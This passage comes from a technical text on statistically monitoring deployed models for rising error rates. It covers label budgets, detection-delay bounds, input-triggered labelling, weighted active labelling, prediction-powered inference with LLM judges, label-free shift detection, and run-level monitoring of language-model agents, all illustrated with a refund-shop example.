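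Cao adapts the idea to labels. The operator keeps a score that starts at 0 and labels every output while the score is at least 0. Each failure raises the score and each success lowers it. When the score falls below 0, the operator resets it and skips labeling for a fixed number of outputs.

For the shop, with a normal risk of 5% and a limit of 10%, a failure adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ and a success subtracts 0.054. The first label is usually a success, and checking then stops. After a failure, reviewers check at least 13 more requests. A checking period averages 3.1 labels, so skipping 60 requests after each period keeps the label rate just under 5%.

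If the error rate then jumps to 20%, each checking period has at least a 10% chance of never ending. By Cao's bounds, the average number of skipped requests is at most 600, and the average delay before the alarm is at most about 840 requests, compared with 4,420 at the fixed rate.

This calculation assumes that every verdict arrives before the next request. With a two-day label delay, the shop would handle 2,000 more requests before it knew whether to continue checking. The reviewers would also have to label up to 1,000 requests a day once the errors began, because the 5% budget limits labelling only while the system is safe.

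Such rules suit alarms better than gates, because a gate needs steady evidence that the risk is low, and the rules collect few labels when the system is working well.

### The unavoidable wait

Suppose an operator labels every hundredth output and the risk rises just after a label. The operator gets no new evidence from the next 99 outputs. Cao proves that adapting the schedule to past labels can't prevent such gaps.

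The result concerns the worst-case delay, which is the average delay for the least favorable moment of change and the least favorable record before it. Let $b$ be the label rate while the system is safe. Let $A$ be the false-alarm scale, meaning that the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ outputs is at most $m/A$. To put the two costs on the same scale, Cao sets $b=c/\log A$ for a constant $c$. Any rule that chooses its requests from its own label history then has a worst-case delay of at least

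$$\left(\frac1{\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)}+\frac1c\right)\log A=\frac{\log A}{\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)}+\frac1b$$

to first order, where $r$ is the new risk. The term with kl is the number of outputs needed for the evidence even if the operator labels all of them. The term $1/b$ is the wait for the next label.

At the shop's threshold, this gives $221+20$ outputs at a label rate of 5% and $221+500$ at 0.2%. "To first order" means that the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\log A$. These terms are not small here, as the largest in the proof would subtract about 154 outputs. The formula therefore shows how the two parts of the total combine but doesn't give the shop a firm minimum.

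The proof compares a world in which the risk has risen with a safe one. Until the next label arrives, a rule that uses only past labels has the same information in both worlds, so it raises alarms equally often in both. Frequent alarms would exceed the false-alarm limit in the safe world, so the rule has to wait for the next label before it can reliably detect the rise.

With a limited label budget, the gaps between labels cannot all be short. Among $K$ outputs with about $bK$ labels, the average gap is about $1/b$ outputs, and the worst-case gap is at least that long. After the first new label, each further output provides at most $\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)$ of information on average for ruling out the closest safe world, and an alarm needs about $\log A$. Almost all of this evidence has to come after the wait for the first new label, so the time needed to gather it adds to that wait.

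This result requires controlling more than the average time to a false alarm. Cao constructs a rule that makes one random choice at the start. With probability $b$ it labels every output forever, and otherwise it raises an alarm at once and never labels anything. If the alarm threshold is high enough when it labels, the average run length is at least $A$ and the rule meets the label budget exactly, yet the bound on the delay has no $1/b$ term. The rule is still useless in practice because it almost always starts with a false alarm.

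We don't know whether any label-history rule can achieve the lower bound. In Cao's simulation, the risk rose from 7% to 14% against a limit of 10%. The fastest of twelve such rules took 4,692 outputs at a label rate of 1% and 20,601 at 0.2%. Its extra delay compared with labelling everything was 33 to 39 times $1/b$, so the unavoidable wait was a small part of the actual delay.

The model also assumes that an output not labelled when it appears is never labelled. But the shop stores its requests, so after a suspicious verdict its reviewers could go back and check the ones they skipped. The lower bound doesn't allow for this later evidence.

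### Letting the inputs trigger labels

An operator can watch the inputs during the gap without needing labels. Cao's input trigger divides the stream into blocks and compares the average input in each block with its usual value. If the difference exceeds a cutoff, the operator labels every output in the next block. The operator sets the cutoff so that ordinary blocks exceed it with probability $b$, which keeps the label rate at $b$ while the inputs stay normal.

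When a harmful change also shifts the inputs, the trigger switches on labelling within a block or two. Cao proves that the delay is then $\log A/\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)$ to first order, so the trigger saves at least about $1/b$ outputs. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs whose mean shifts by a fixed amount.

The alarm still depends only on labels, because unlabelled outputs leave the bettor's wealth unchanged and the operator decides whether to label a block before any of its outputs appear. An unusual input can lead the operator to request labels, but it can't count as evidence of harm.

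Skipped outputs affect the choice between the e-detectors described earlier. In one test with no change, Cao set a threshold of 10,000 and added money to the Shiryaev–Roberts version at every output, labelled or not. That version raised a false alarm in all 500 runs within 205,000 outputs, while CUSUM did so in at most three runs. An operator who prefers Shiryaev–Roberts can instead add money only when a label arrives.

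### The income study

Cao tested these rules on a classifier that predicts people's income from US census survey data. The model was trained on Californian records and misclassified 17.1% of held-out ones. Its error rate was 14.9% on records from Washington, DC, and 27.8% on records from South Dakota. The inputs had shifted by similar amounts in both places, slightly more in DC. A monitor that raised an alarm at a given size of shift would have treated the two alike.

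The risk limit was 20.1% and the threshold was one million. Each of the 500 runs began with 5,000 Californian records and then switched to another state for up to 200,000 records. The table shows the average number of South Dakotan records before an alarm, with runs that raised no alarm counted as 200,000.

| Label rate while safe | Fixed rate | Past labels (fastest of three rules) | Input trigger |
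|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82,920 | 3,972 | 1,156 |
| 0.5% | 155,557 | 7,010 | 1,225 |
| 0.2% | 195,950 | 16,255 | 1,293 |

Labelling every record gave a delay of 878. The input trigger's delay was close to this at all three budgets, while the delay of the label-history rules roughly quadrupled as the budget fell to a fifth. At the lowest budget, the fixed rate raised no alarm in 460 of the 500 runs.

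Labeling at a fixed rate raises the alarm slowly, but it doesn't waste labels. At a rate of 1%, the alarm takes 82,920 records, of which about 830 are labeled. That is roughly as many labels as it needs when reviewers check everything. The other rules are faster mainly because they label far more often after the change. An operator whose reviewers can never check more than 50 outputs a day can't get this speedup.

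Results were similar for West Virginia and Montana, the other two harmful cases, and for a second task, predicting commuting times. Cao chose the harmful states because they showed a clear rise in error and a large shift in the inputs. The study therefore shows how well a trigger works when a large shift in the inputs accompanies harm, but not how often the two occur together.

### What a harmless shift costs

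After the switch to DC, the input trigger raised the label rate from a nominal 1% or less to between 99.79% and 99.87%, although the model had become more accurate. The rate stayed there for all 200,000 records. In the commuting study, a harmless shift to Alaska had the same effect.

The shop could face this problem every December. A harmless rise in requests about late parcels would set off the trigger, which would then require 1,000 labels a day from staff who can provide only 50.

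Cao tested a remedy in which the operator also bets that the risk is below the limit. Once there is enough evidence that it is, the operator accepts the new inputs as normal. In DC this cut labelling to about 2% of the records over the whole period, and to between 0.15% and 0.70% in the second half. The delays in the harmful states did not change. But each reset needed at least 2,000 labels, which is 40 days of reviewing at the shop. Cao tested the remedy only on the income data.

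### A hybrid for changes the inputs don't show

An input trigger can miss harm completely if the inputs stay the same, as they do after the shop changes its refund policy in January. Cao simulated such a change by keeping the Californian inputs and flipping 15% of the verdicts, which raised the error rate to 27%. If the inputs are independent and their distribution stays the same, the lower bound with the $1/b$ wait applies to every rule, including those that watch the inputs.

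Cao's hybrid runs the input trigger and a label-history rule side by side, with half the budget each. Reviewers label an output when either calls for it, and all the labels feed the same bet. The label-history rule updates its score only with the labels it requested, so the trigger can't disturb its schedule. These are the average delays when the inputs don't change:

| Label rate while safe | Past labels only | Input trigger only | Hybrid |
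|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,273 | 136,060 | 9,614 |
| 0.5% | 9,653 | 171,413 | 17,597 |
| 0.2% | 22,424 | 193,622 | 41,934 |

The hybrid takes 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as the label-history rule does with the full budget, because halving the budget roughly doubles the waiting time between checks. In the three harmful states, its delay is within 3% of the input trigger's. This seems a good trade for an operator who can't predict what kind of change will occur, but the hybrid also requests nearly every label after a harmless shift.

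Small details can disable the label-history part. In one version of the income study, Cao rounded the steps of the score, so the score tended to rise only when the error rate was above 21.9%. At an error rate of 21%, just over the limit, that rule raised no alarm in 472 of 500 runs of a million records. A version with different rounding and no cap on the score raised an alarm in every run, after about 104,000 records on average.

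### Choosing individual cases

Before each output appears, these rules determine whether it will be labelled, so the labelled outputs are typical of the traffic at that time. An operator may prefer to look at each output first and label doubtful ones more often. The plain average of the labels is then biased, as it is when subgroups have different sampling rates.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests are doubtful, and the model gets 24% of those and 4% of the other 900 wrong. Its overall risk is then 6%. The shop labels each doubtful request with probability 1/4 and each routine one with probability 1/36, which gives about 25 labels from each group. On average, reviewers find six errors in the doubtful group and one in the routine group. Seven errors in 50 labels is an error rate of 14%, above the limit of 10%.

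*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects the bias by dividing each labelled loss by the probability that its case would be labelled. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. At the shop, each error in the doubtful group counts as 4 and each error in the routine group as 36. The weighted total is $6\times4+1\times36=60$ errors among 1,000 requests, or 6%.

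Let $q(x)$ be the probability of labelling a case with input $x$, and let $\xi$ be 1 if the operator labels it and 0 otherwise. The weighted loss $\xi\ell/q(x)$ has the same mean as the loss $\ell$, for the same reason as the importance-weighted losses used to evaluate a new policy on old records. The operator must know $q(x)$ exactly and decide at random, with that probability, whether to label each case. If a reviewer picks cases by intuition, $q(x)$ is unknown and the weighted loss can't be computed.

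Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, put this weighted loss into a bet. To certify that the risk is below $\tau$, the bettor multiplies the wealth at each output by

$$1+\lambda_t\left(\tau-\frac{\xi_t}{q_t(x_t)}\,\ell_t\right).$$

If the risk is at least $\tau$, this factor has a mean of at most 1 given the past, so Ville's inequality applies as before. The operator may revise the labelling rule $q_t$ and the stake $\lambda_t$ after every output, as long as both depend only on earlier data. Unlabelled outputs and labelled successes raise the wealth slightly, but a labelled failure lowers it far more than in the ordinary bet.

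### Why small probabilities are expensive

A failure in a rarely labelled group has a large weight, and the bettor must be able to pay for it. If $q_{\min}$ is the smallest labelling probability, the factor stays nonnegative only if

$$\lambda\le\frac{1}{1/q_{\min}-\tau}.$$

A small $q_{\min}$ therefore limits the bettor to small bets on every output, including those in frequently labelled groups. The table shows how many outputs are needed to certify a limit of 10% at an error level of 5%, if reviewers find no failures and the bettor always stakes the maximum.

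| Smallest labelling probability | Largest stake | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 598 |
| 1 in 36 | 0.028 | 1,077 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 2,995 |

If each output has a 5% chance of being labeled, the 598 outputs yield about 30 labels, close to the 29 clean labels that the ordinary bet needs. The shop's scheme with labeling probabilities of 1/4 and 1/36 uses the same number of labels per day but takes almost twice as long to certify even a perfect record.

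Small probabilities also make the estimate noisier. In the shop's scheme, each error among the routine labels adds 3.6 percentage points to the day's estimate.

Cao tested a rule of this kind on the income data at a label rate of 0.5%. The rule was more likely to label a case if a model predicted that the classifier would get it wrong, and the lowest probability of labelling a case was a tenth of the average rate. It raised no alarm in any of 1,500 runs across the three harmful states. The same kind of weighted bet raised an alarm in 854 of those runs when every case was equally likely to be labelled. Cao attributes the failure to the low minimum probability, which limited the stakes, and to the error predictor, which underestimated the risk in the new states by 7 to 10 percentage points.

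Never labeling routine requests is worse, because no method can then tell whether the model gets them all right or gets many wrong. A valid alarm could go off only if errors on doubtful requests alone exceeded 10% of all requests, which is impossible because doubtful requests make up exactly 10% of the total.

### How much choosing cases saves

Xu and colleagues derive the best labelling probabilities for a given budget. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the standard deviation of the loss among cases with input $x$, which is 0 if the input determines the loss. If the operator labels a share $B$ of outputs on average and predicted labels already account for each case's expected loss, the best probability is

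$$q^*(x)=B\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)]},$$

provided that it never exceeds 1. The formula favors uncertain cases. A case that is sure to fail needs no label.

For the shop, the best labelling probabilities are about 9.7% for doubtful requests and 4.5% for routine ones, and most labels still go to routine requests. Compared with labelling every request with probability 5%, this lowers the variance of the estimate by only 9%, while labelling equal numbers from both groups, a plausible way to focus on doubtful requests, raises it by 25%.

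The savings are larger when the inputs show where nearly all the uncertainty is. If the model got half of the doubtful requests wrong but only one routine request in 1,000, the best labeling probabilities would cut the variance by 73%.

Xu and colleagues also give a lower bound on how fast the wealth grows. With the best probabilities and predictions, the average growth of its logarithm per output is at least

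$$\frac{(\tau-r)^2}{4\left((\tau-r)^2+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)]^2/B+v\right)},$$

where $r$ is the true risk and $v$ is the variance of the loss. The bound holds when the optimal stake is small enough for the smallest labelling probability. When labels are scarce, the term with $B$ dominates, so halving the budget roughly halves the growth per output and the total number of labels stays about the same.

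In their experiments, they adjusted how cautious a classifier should be so that its risk stayed below 10%, with an error level of 5% and a label budget of 30%. On simulated data and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, choosing which cases to label by their estimated uncertainty gave less cautious settings than labelling the same number at random. All the methods kept the share of unsafe runs below 5%. The simulation favored active labelling because it counted only false positives as losses. These can't occur in cases scored below the cutoff, which made up more than half of all cases at the best cutoff, so the operator could skip labelling those cases without losing any information.

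Later evidence for uncertainty-based labelling is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) studied an estimator that Zrnic and Candès proposed in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024). The estimator uses a model's prediction for every case and corrects for prediction error with weighted labels. On three real datasets (politeness ratings, wine reviews and a post-election survey) and one synthetic one, a method that soon settled on a constant labelling probability gave intervals about as narrow as those from uncertainty-based labelling, and slightly narrower on two of the four.

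Their analysis explains part of this. If the model's prediction is $f$ and the labelling probability is $p$, labelling contributes

$$\frac1p\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\ell-f)^2\right]$$

to the variance. A rule that ignores the current input can only reduce this term by making $p$ as large as the budget allows, so past uncertainty estimates don't help it. But the argument doesn't apply to rules that use the current input, which could still do better if they had good uncertainty estimates. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that the quality of these estimates decides the matter, and that poor ones lead to noisy results and wide intervals.

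Sfyraki and Wang also prove an error bound that holds at all times up to a planned end $T$, where the original paper had only large-sample guarantees. If $S_t$ is the sum of the variances up to output $t$, and $\mu$ is the true mean, the error is, once $S_t$ is large enough, at most

$$\frac{4\sqrt{S_t\,\log(\log T/\delta)}}{T}+\left(1-\frac tT\right)|\mu| .$$

The last term appears because the running total is divided by $T$ from the start, as if all future losses were zero. Halfway through, with a true risk of 6%, this term adds 3 percentage points. An operator could avoid it by dividing by $t$ instead. A bigger obstacle is that $S_t$ is unknown in practice. The experiments used ordinary large-sample intervals at the planned end, so they don't test an anytime-valid certificate.

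Choosing which cases to label is more natural when the operator can pick any case from a fixed evaluation set. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) directs each query toward the cases expected to help most in ruling out the two ends of the current confidence interval. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predicted corrections to guide which records in a dataset to verify, and its method typically reached its target precision with substantially fewer checks than other anytime-valid methods.

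For a live stream, mixing the uncertainty-based probability with the fixed rate limits the damage from poor uncertainty estimates. Zrnic and Candès average the two. Every case then has at least half the chance of being labelled that it would have at the fixed rate, so at the shop no failure could count for more than 40 requests.

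## Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

A language model judge could grade all 1,000 of the shop's daily refund decisions, while the reviewers can check only 50. The judge's grades are *predicted labels*, and some would be wrong. If the operator averaged them, the estimate would be off by the judge's average error, no matter how many decisions the judge graded. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the reviewers' verdicts to estimate that error and subtract it.

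Suppose the judge flags 114 of the 950 unchecked requests as wrong, or 12%. Among the 50 checked requests, the judge flags seven (14%) and the reviewers find five wrong (10%). The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too high on these 50, and subtracting that from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 8% for the day.

In general, let $f$ be the predicted loss of an output and $\ell$ its true loss. With $n$ labelled outputs, $N$ unlabelled ones and a weight $\eta$ that sets how far the estimate relies on the predictions, the estimator is

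$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j\ \text{unlabelled}} f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}(\ell_i-\eta f_i).$$

The example used $\eta=1$. At $\eta=0$ the predictions drop out and only the average of the true labels is left. If the operator picks the labelled outputs at random, predictions have the same mean in both groups, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}[f]+\mathbb{E}[\ell]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[f]=\mathbb{E}[\ell].$$

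The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is very inaccurate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians already knew the version with $\eta=1$ as the difference estimator.

### How accurate the judge must be

A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier. For independent outputs, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell-\eta f)}{n}.$$

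With many unlabelled outputs, the first term is small and the second decides whether the predictions help.

If the true risk is 10%, the true losses have a variance of $0.10\times0.90=0.09$. Suppose the judge disagrees with the reviewers on 10% of requests, split evenly between missed failures and false flags. The difference $\ell-f$ is then 1 in 5% of cases, −1 in another 5% and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.10. Relying fully on this judge is slightly worse than ignoring it. If the judge disagrees on only 3% of requests, the variance falls to 0.03, a third of the variance of the true losses, and the operator needs a third as many labels for the same precision.

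This judge agrees with reviewers 90% of the time, but it misses half of all failures, and half of its flags are wrong. A judge that approved every request would also agree with them 90% of the time.

The operator can do better by choosing the weight. The variance is smallest at

$$\eta^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

and with many unlabelled outputs it is then $(1-\rho^2)$ times the variance from true labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between true and predicted losses. At a risk of 10%, with balanced errors, this gives:

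| Disagreement | Variance at full weight | Variance at the best weight | Labels saved at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.072 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.043 | 52% |
| 3% | 0.030 | 0.028 | 69% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 89% |

The larger savings require a judge that is clearly better at the task than the system it grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no method of correcting its bias can save more than half the true labels. In the paper's experiments on exam questions and chat responses, savings above half were rare and occurred only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. An operator who deploys the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and so can't expect savings that large.

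### Why rare failures gain less

The lower the risk, the less often the judge can disagree with the true labels and still reduce the variance. At a risk of 1%, the true losses have a variance of about 0.01, so a judge that disagrees on 1% of outputs does not reduce the variance when its predictions get full weight. To cut the variance to a third, the judge can disagree on only one output in 300.

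False flags are usually the main obstacle, because good outputs far outnumber failures. Suppose one output in 1,000 fails, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of the good outputs. About 20 of every 21 flags are then false. Relying fully on this judge raises the variance about twentyfold, and the best weight saves only about 5% of the labels.

Predictions also can't lower the minimum number of clean labels needed for a certificate. If the judge flags nothing, the system may be perfect, or one output in 1,000 may fail in a way the judge can't detect. The predictions are identical in both cases, so only true labels can distinguish them. Ruling out the second case at an error level of 5% still takes 2,995 clean labels.

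When failures are rare, a random sample often contains none, so it can't be used to estimate how many the judge misses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies failure rates down to a few in 100,000. In most of its test cases, using the label budget for direct sampling produced no failures.

### Learning the weight from few labels

The best weight depends on the covariance between true and predicted losses, which the operator must estimate from labelled outputs. With few labels, error in the weight can make the final estimate worse than it would be without the predictions. Mani and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed data and unlimited unlabelled cases, tuning the weight helps only if the correlation between true and predicted losses exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.14 with 50 labels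 and 0.35 with ten. The judge that disagrees on 10% of requests has a correlation of 0.44, which exceeds both, though the rule is somewhat different for losses of 0 and 1.

They also find that using the same labels to choose the weight and estimate the risk biases the estimate and can make the usual interval too narrow. One remedy is to split the labels in two, choose the weight on one half, estimate the risk on the other, and then swap the halves. For a monitor that runs for months, it is simpler to choose today's weight from earlier labels.

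### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang and colleagues build the estimator into an anytime-valid alarm. They keep the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, $L_t>U_0+\varepsilon$, and change only how the operator computes the two bounds:

1. Before deployment, the operator pairs each labelled case with its own block of unlabelled ones. Each pair gives one prediction-powered estimate of the risk, and a betting bound on their mean gives the upper bound $U_0$ on the original risk.
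2. In each round $t$ after deployment, the operator collects a few labelled outputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones, and computes the estimate $\hat R_t$ with a weight $\eta_t$.
3. The average of these estimates, minus a margin from the empirical-Bernstein mixture, is the lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk.

The weight $\eta_t$ comes from the formula for $\eta^*$, with the covariance and variance estimated over the previous 60 rounds. Because $\eta_t$ uses only earlier data, each estimate has the right mean given the past, so the original test's limit on false alarms still holds. This guarantee requires independent data and random labelling within each round, and it assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are correct, but it needs no assumptions about the judge or the kind of drift.

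### What the rescaling costs

The empirical-Bernstein bound requires observations between 0 and 1, but a prediction-powered estimate can lie anywhere from $-\eta$ to $1+\eta$. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the largest permitted weight, $\eta_{\max}$, to each estimate and divide the result by $1+2\eta_{\max}$. At a maximum weight of 1, this shrinks the gap between the risk and the limit to a third and the variance to a ninth. However, part of the bound doesn't shrink with the variance, and that part now makes up a larger share of the bound.

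Their approximate formula for the detection delay shows the effect. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between risk and limit, $v$ the variance of one round's estimate, and $c=1+2\eta$. If the risk is above the limit from the first day, the number of rounds before an alarm is about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda\Delta/c-\psi(\lambda)\,v/c^2},$$

with the stake $\lambda$ and the function $\psi$ from the empirical-Bernstein bound. The table applies this to a refund model with a true risk of 20%, a fixed limit of 10% and an error level of 5%. Each round has one label and 19 unlabelled requests, the judge's errors are balanced, and the stake is the best one for each row.

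| Judge | Weight | Variance per round | Labels before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.160 | 134 |
| Disagrees on 10% | 1 | 0.108 | 173 |
| Disagrees on 3% | 1 | 0.038 | 125 |
| Disagrees on 3% | 0.5 | 0.057 | 105 |
| Never disagrees | 1 | 0.008 | 100 |

The first judge lowers the variance by a third but still delays the alarm. The second cuts the variance to a quarter but saves only nine labels at full weight. Without the rescaling, it would have needed about 59 labels. A lower cap on the weight works better here even though it leaves more variance, so the weight with the smallest variance doesn't always detect harm soonest.

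The penalty is smaller when the rise in risk is smaller, because the variance then dominates. If the true risk is 12% instead of 20%, the judge that disagrees on 3% of requests reduces the labels needed from about 1,780 to 1,090.

The size of a round also affects how long an alarm takes. However many labels each round contains, the formula gives at least $c\log(1/\delta)/\Delta$ rounds, which in this example is 30 without predictions and 90 at full weight. If the shop pooled each day's 50 labels into one round, an alarm at full weight would take at least 90 days, whereas using one label per round would give it 50 rounds a day.

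GLIDE, a software library for evaluating AI systems, offers this kind of monitor. Its guide to the method, *Monitors*, gives weekly batches as an example, but such large batches would be a poor choice for the exact bound. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a version of the monitor that relies on a large-sample approximation. Each batch then needs enough labels for its estimate to be roughly normally distributed, so one label per round would be too few.

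### Detection times in the experiments

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per round, so the number of rounds equals the number of true labels. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far higher than the shop's 5%.

The first task was image classification with slowly increasing noise. A much larger network supplied the predicted labels. The running risk passed the tolerated level at round 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about round 760, and the monitor using only true labels did so at about round 800. After the risk became too high, they therefore needed about 160 and 200 true labels, respectively, to detect it.

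They then used the monitored classifier to predict its own losses. This can't work with a loss of 0 or 1, because each answer is compared with itself and every predicted loss is 0. With a squared loss, which also depends on the classifier's confidence, the monitor using these predictions raised an alarm at about round 760, compared with 790 using true labels alone.

In the second task, a small language model answered multiple-choice and similar questions, and harder ones arrived from round 200. The risk passed the tolerated level at round 280. The alarm came at about round 500 with a language-model judge and 530 without. Better judges brought it forward:

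| Judge | Alarm at fixed full weight | Alarm with adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the best judge, the delay after round 280 was 170 labels, about a third less than with true labels alone. Using the weakest judge at full weight barely shortened the delay. In further image tests with inaccurate predictors, the adaptive version did about as well as true labels alone, while the fixed weight could do worse.

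The telecommunications task monitored a neural network that decodes radio signals as the direction of the signal path drifts. Each block of transmissions had one test symbol known to the receiver in advance, which served as the true label, and 32 unlabelled data symbols. With the decoder's own outputs as the predicted labels, the alarm again came earlier on average than with the test symbols alone.

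These savings are modest, which fits the rescaling penalty. They also come from monitoring an average over all cases, which can hide a problem in one group. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, combined a cheap judge that scores every response with an expensive one that scores a sample and is treated as the truth. When quality fell slightly on one topic, in a way the cheap judge couldn't detect, a single prediction-powered monitor for all topics never detected the drop, whether the expensive judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of responses. Separate monitors for each topic detected it at all three rates. The predictions also added to the cost, since each call to the cheap judge cost an eighth as much as a call to the expensive one.

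### Monitoring without true labels in deployment

For some systems, labels come too late to be useful. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor such systems using only labels from before deployment. They train a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors, flag cases whose estimated error exceeds a chosen cutoff, and track the share of cases flagged.

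Let $F$ be the share of cases flagged since deployment, $a$ the share flagged although the output was right, and $m$ the share of failures that went unflagged. Then

$$\text{running risk}=F-a+m .$$

The operator sees only $F$. Amoukou and colleagues replace $a$ with $a_0$, its value in the labelled data from before deployment, and drop $m$, which gives the lower bound $F-a_0$. They allow for sampling error with a confidence sequence. The bound is valid if false flags are no more common in deployment than before, so that $a\le a_0$.

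A harmless change can break this assumption. Suppose that before launch the error model flags 8% of the shop's requests, and half of those decisions are wrong, so $a_0$ is 4%. In December, unusual but easy requests push the flagged share to 20%, while flagged decisions that are wrong still make up 4% of all requests. The bound approaches 16%, well above the limit, and more data makes a false alarm more likely. After January's policy change, the requests look the same as before, so the flagged share stays at 8% and there is no alarm, even if the deployed model now gets a third of the requests wrong.

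Amoukou and colleagues found that their assumption held in only about half of their test cases, though the violations were often smaller than one percentage point. They tested the method on over 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, counting a shift as harmful if the same monitor would have detected it using the true errors. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors directly detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false.

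On US census data, they trained an income classifier for each state and applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Direct averaging detected 1% of harmful shifts. These main results come from a more sensitive test, which looks for a rise in failures that the error model can recognize. The test that bounds all failures had fewer false alarms but missed far more harmful shifts, including all of those in one of the four datasets.

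### Models that adapt after deployment

In test-time adaptation, a model keeps updating itself on unlabelled inputs. This can help it cope with new conditions, but it can also make the model collapse, for example into giving every input the same answer. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the label-free approach to such models. They flag cases where the model's uncertainty exceeds a cutoff, and after every update they reset the cutoff using the same 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment.

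Their assumption, $a\le a_0+m$, is weaker because missed failures can offset extra false flags. For losses of 0 and 1, the identity above shows that $F-a_0$ is a valid lower bound exactly when this assumption holds. Assuming it therefore amounts to assuming that the bound is valid, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

Those experiments tested the monitor with four methods of adapting models on several image streams, and the results were encouraging. The monitor raised alarms within 25 steps when heavy noise appeared in the images, and it also detected the harm when yearbook portraits changed over the decades. It raised no alarm on unchanged images or on satellite photos, where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. It detected a deliberately induced model collapse soon after it occurred. Using 100 labelled cases instead of 1,000 made little difference,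 apart from a slight delay under gradual drift.

The assumption mostly held after a short initial period, but it failed throughout for a model that didn't adapt under heavy noise. For methods that adapt only a model's last layer, uncertainty separated good and bad outputs so poorly that the monitor missed severe harm until uncertainty was replaced with a different score. In the image test of Zhang and colleagues, the same label-free approach never raised an alarm, while an approach using one label per round raised one at round 760. That comparison may be unfair to the label-free approach, since the monitored model was fixed.

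### What a small labelled sample buys

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption requires labels from the deployed system. An operator who has such labels can use them to estimate the risk directly, without the assumption.

At the shop, one day of reviewing would show that December's alarm was false. Among 50 randomly chosen flagged requests, reviewers would find about ten wrong decisions, not the 25 expected from the error rate before launch. False flags would then make up about 16% of all requests instead of 4%, which accounts for the whole rise. In January, labeling a random sample of all requests would reveal the failures that the error model can't detect, and prediction-powered monitoring would include them through its correction.

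Zhang and colleagues also describe a compromise for when labels arrive only in some rounds, which uses the prediction-powered estimate in those rounds and the label-free bound in the others. The guarantee then again depends on the assumption about false flags. The shop doesn't need this compromise because it can spread its 50 labels over the whole day. If it also runs a label-free monitor, the best response to an alarm is probably to send the reviewers more requests.

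## Stopping and auditing language-model agents

A language-model agent handles a request in many steps. If the shop replaced its refund model with an agent, one *run* might consist of reading the customer's messages, looking up the parcel, checking the policy and paying the refund. A reviewer can usually judge only the finished run, so each run yields one true label, however many steps it takes. The operator has to use evidence from the current run's steps to decide whether to stop it, and labels from many runs to decide whether to keep using the agent.

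### One run or a whole deployment

A run monitor tests the hypothesis that the current run will succeed, checking the evidence after every step. Its error level bounds the chance that it ever stops a run that would have succeeded. This bound applies to each run separately, so among 1,000 such runs, a monitor at a 5% level stops up to about 50 on average. An alarm test for the deployment checks whether the agent's risk is within the limit, using one label per run. At the same 5% level, it has at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarm over all 1,000 runs.

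To match that, a run monitor would have to keep the chance of stopping any of the 1,000 good runs at 5%, so each run would get an error level of 1 in 20,000. The bettor's wealth would then have to reach 20,000 instead of 20 within a single run. Setting the threshold from past runs would require about 60,000 good runs.

A run-level guarantee also doesn't bound the agent's failure rate. Suppose a monitor stops 5% of good runs and 40% of failing ones. Per 1,000 runs, this gives:

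| Agent's failure rate | Good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Share of alarms that are right | Failure rate among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 8 | 14% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 45 | 40 | 47% | 6.6% |
| 40% | 30 | 160 | 84% | 29.6% |

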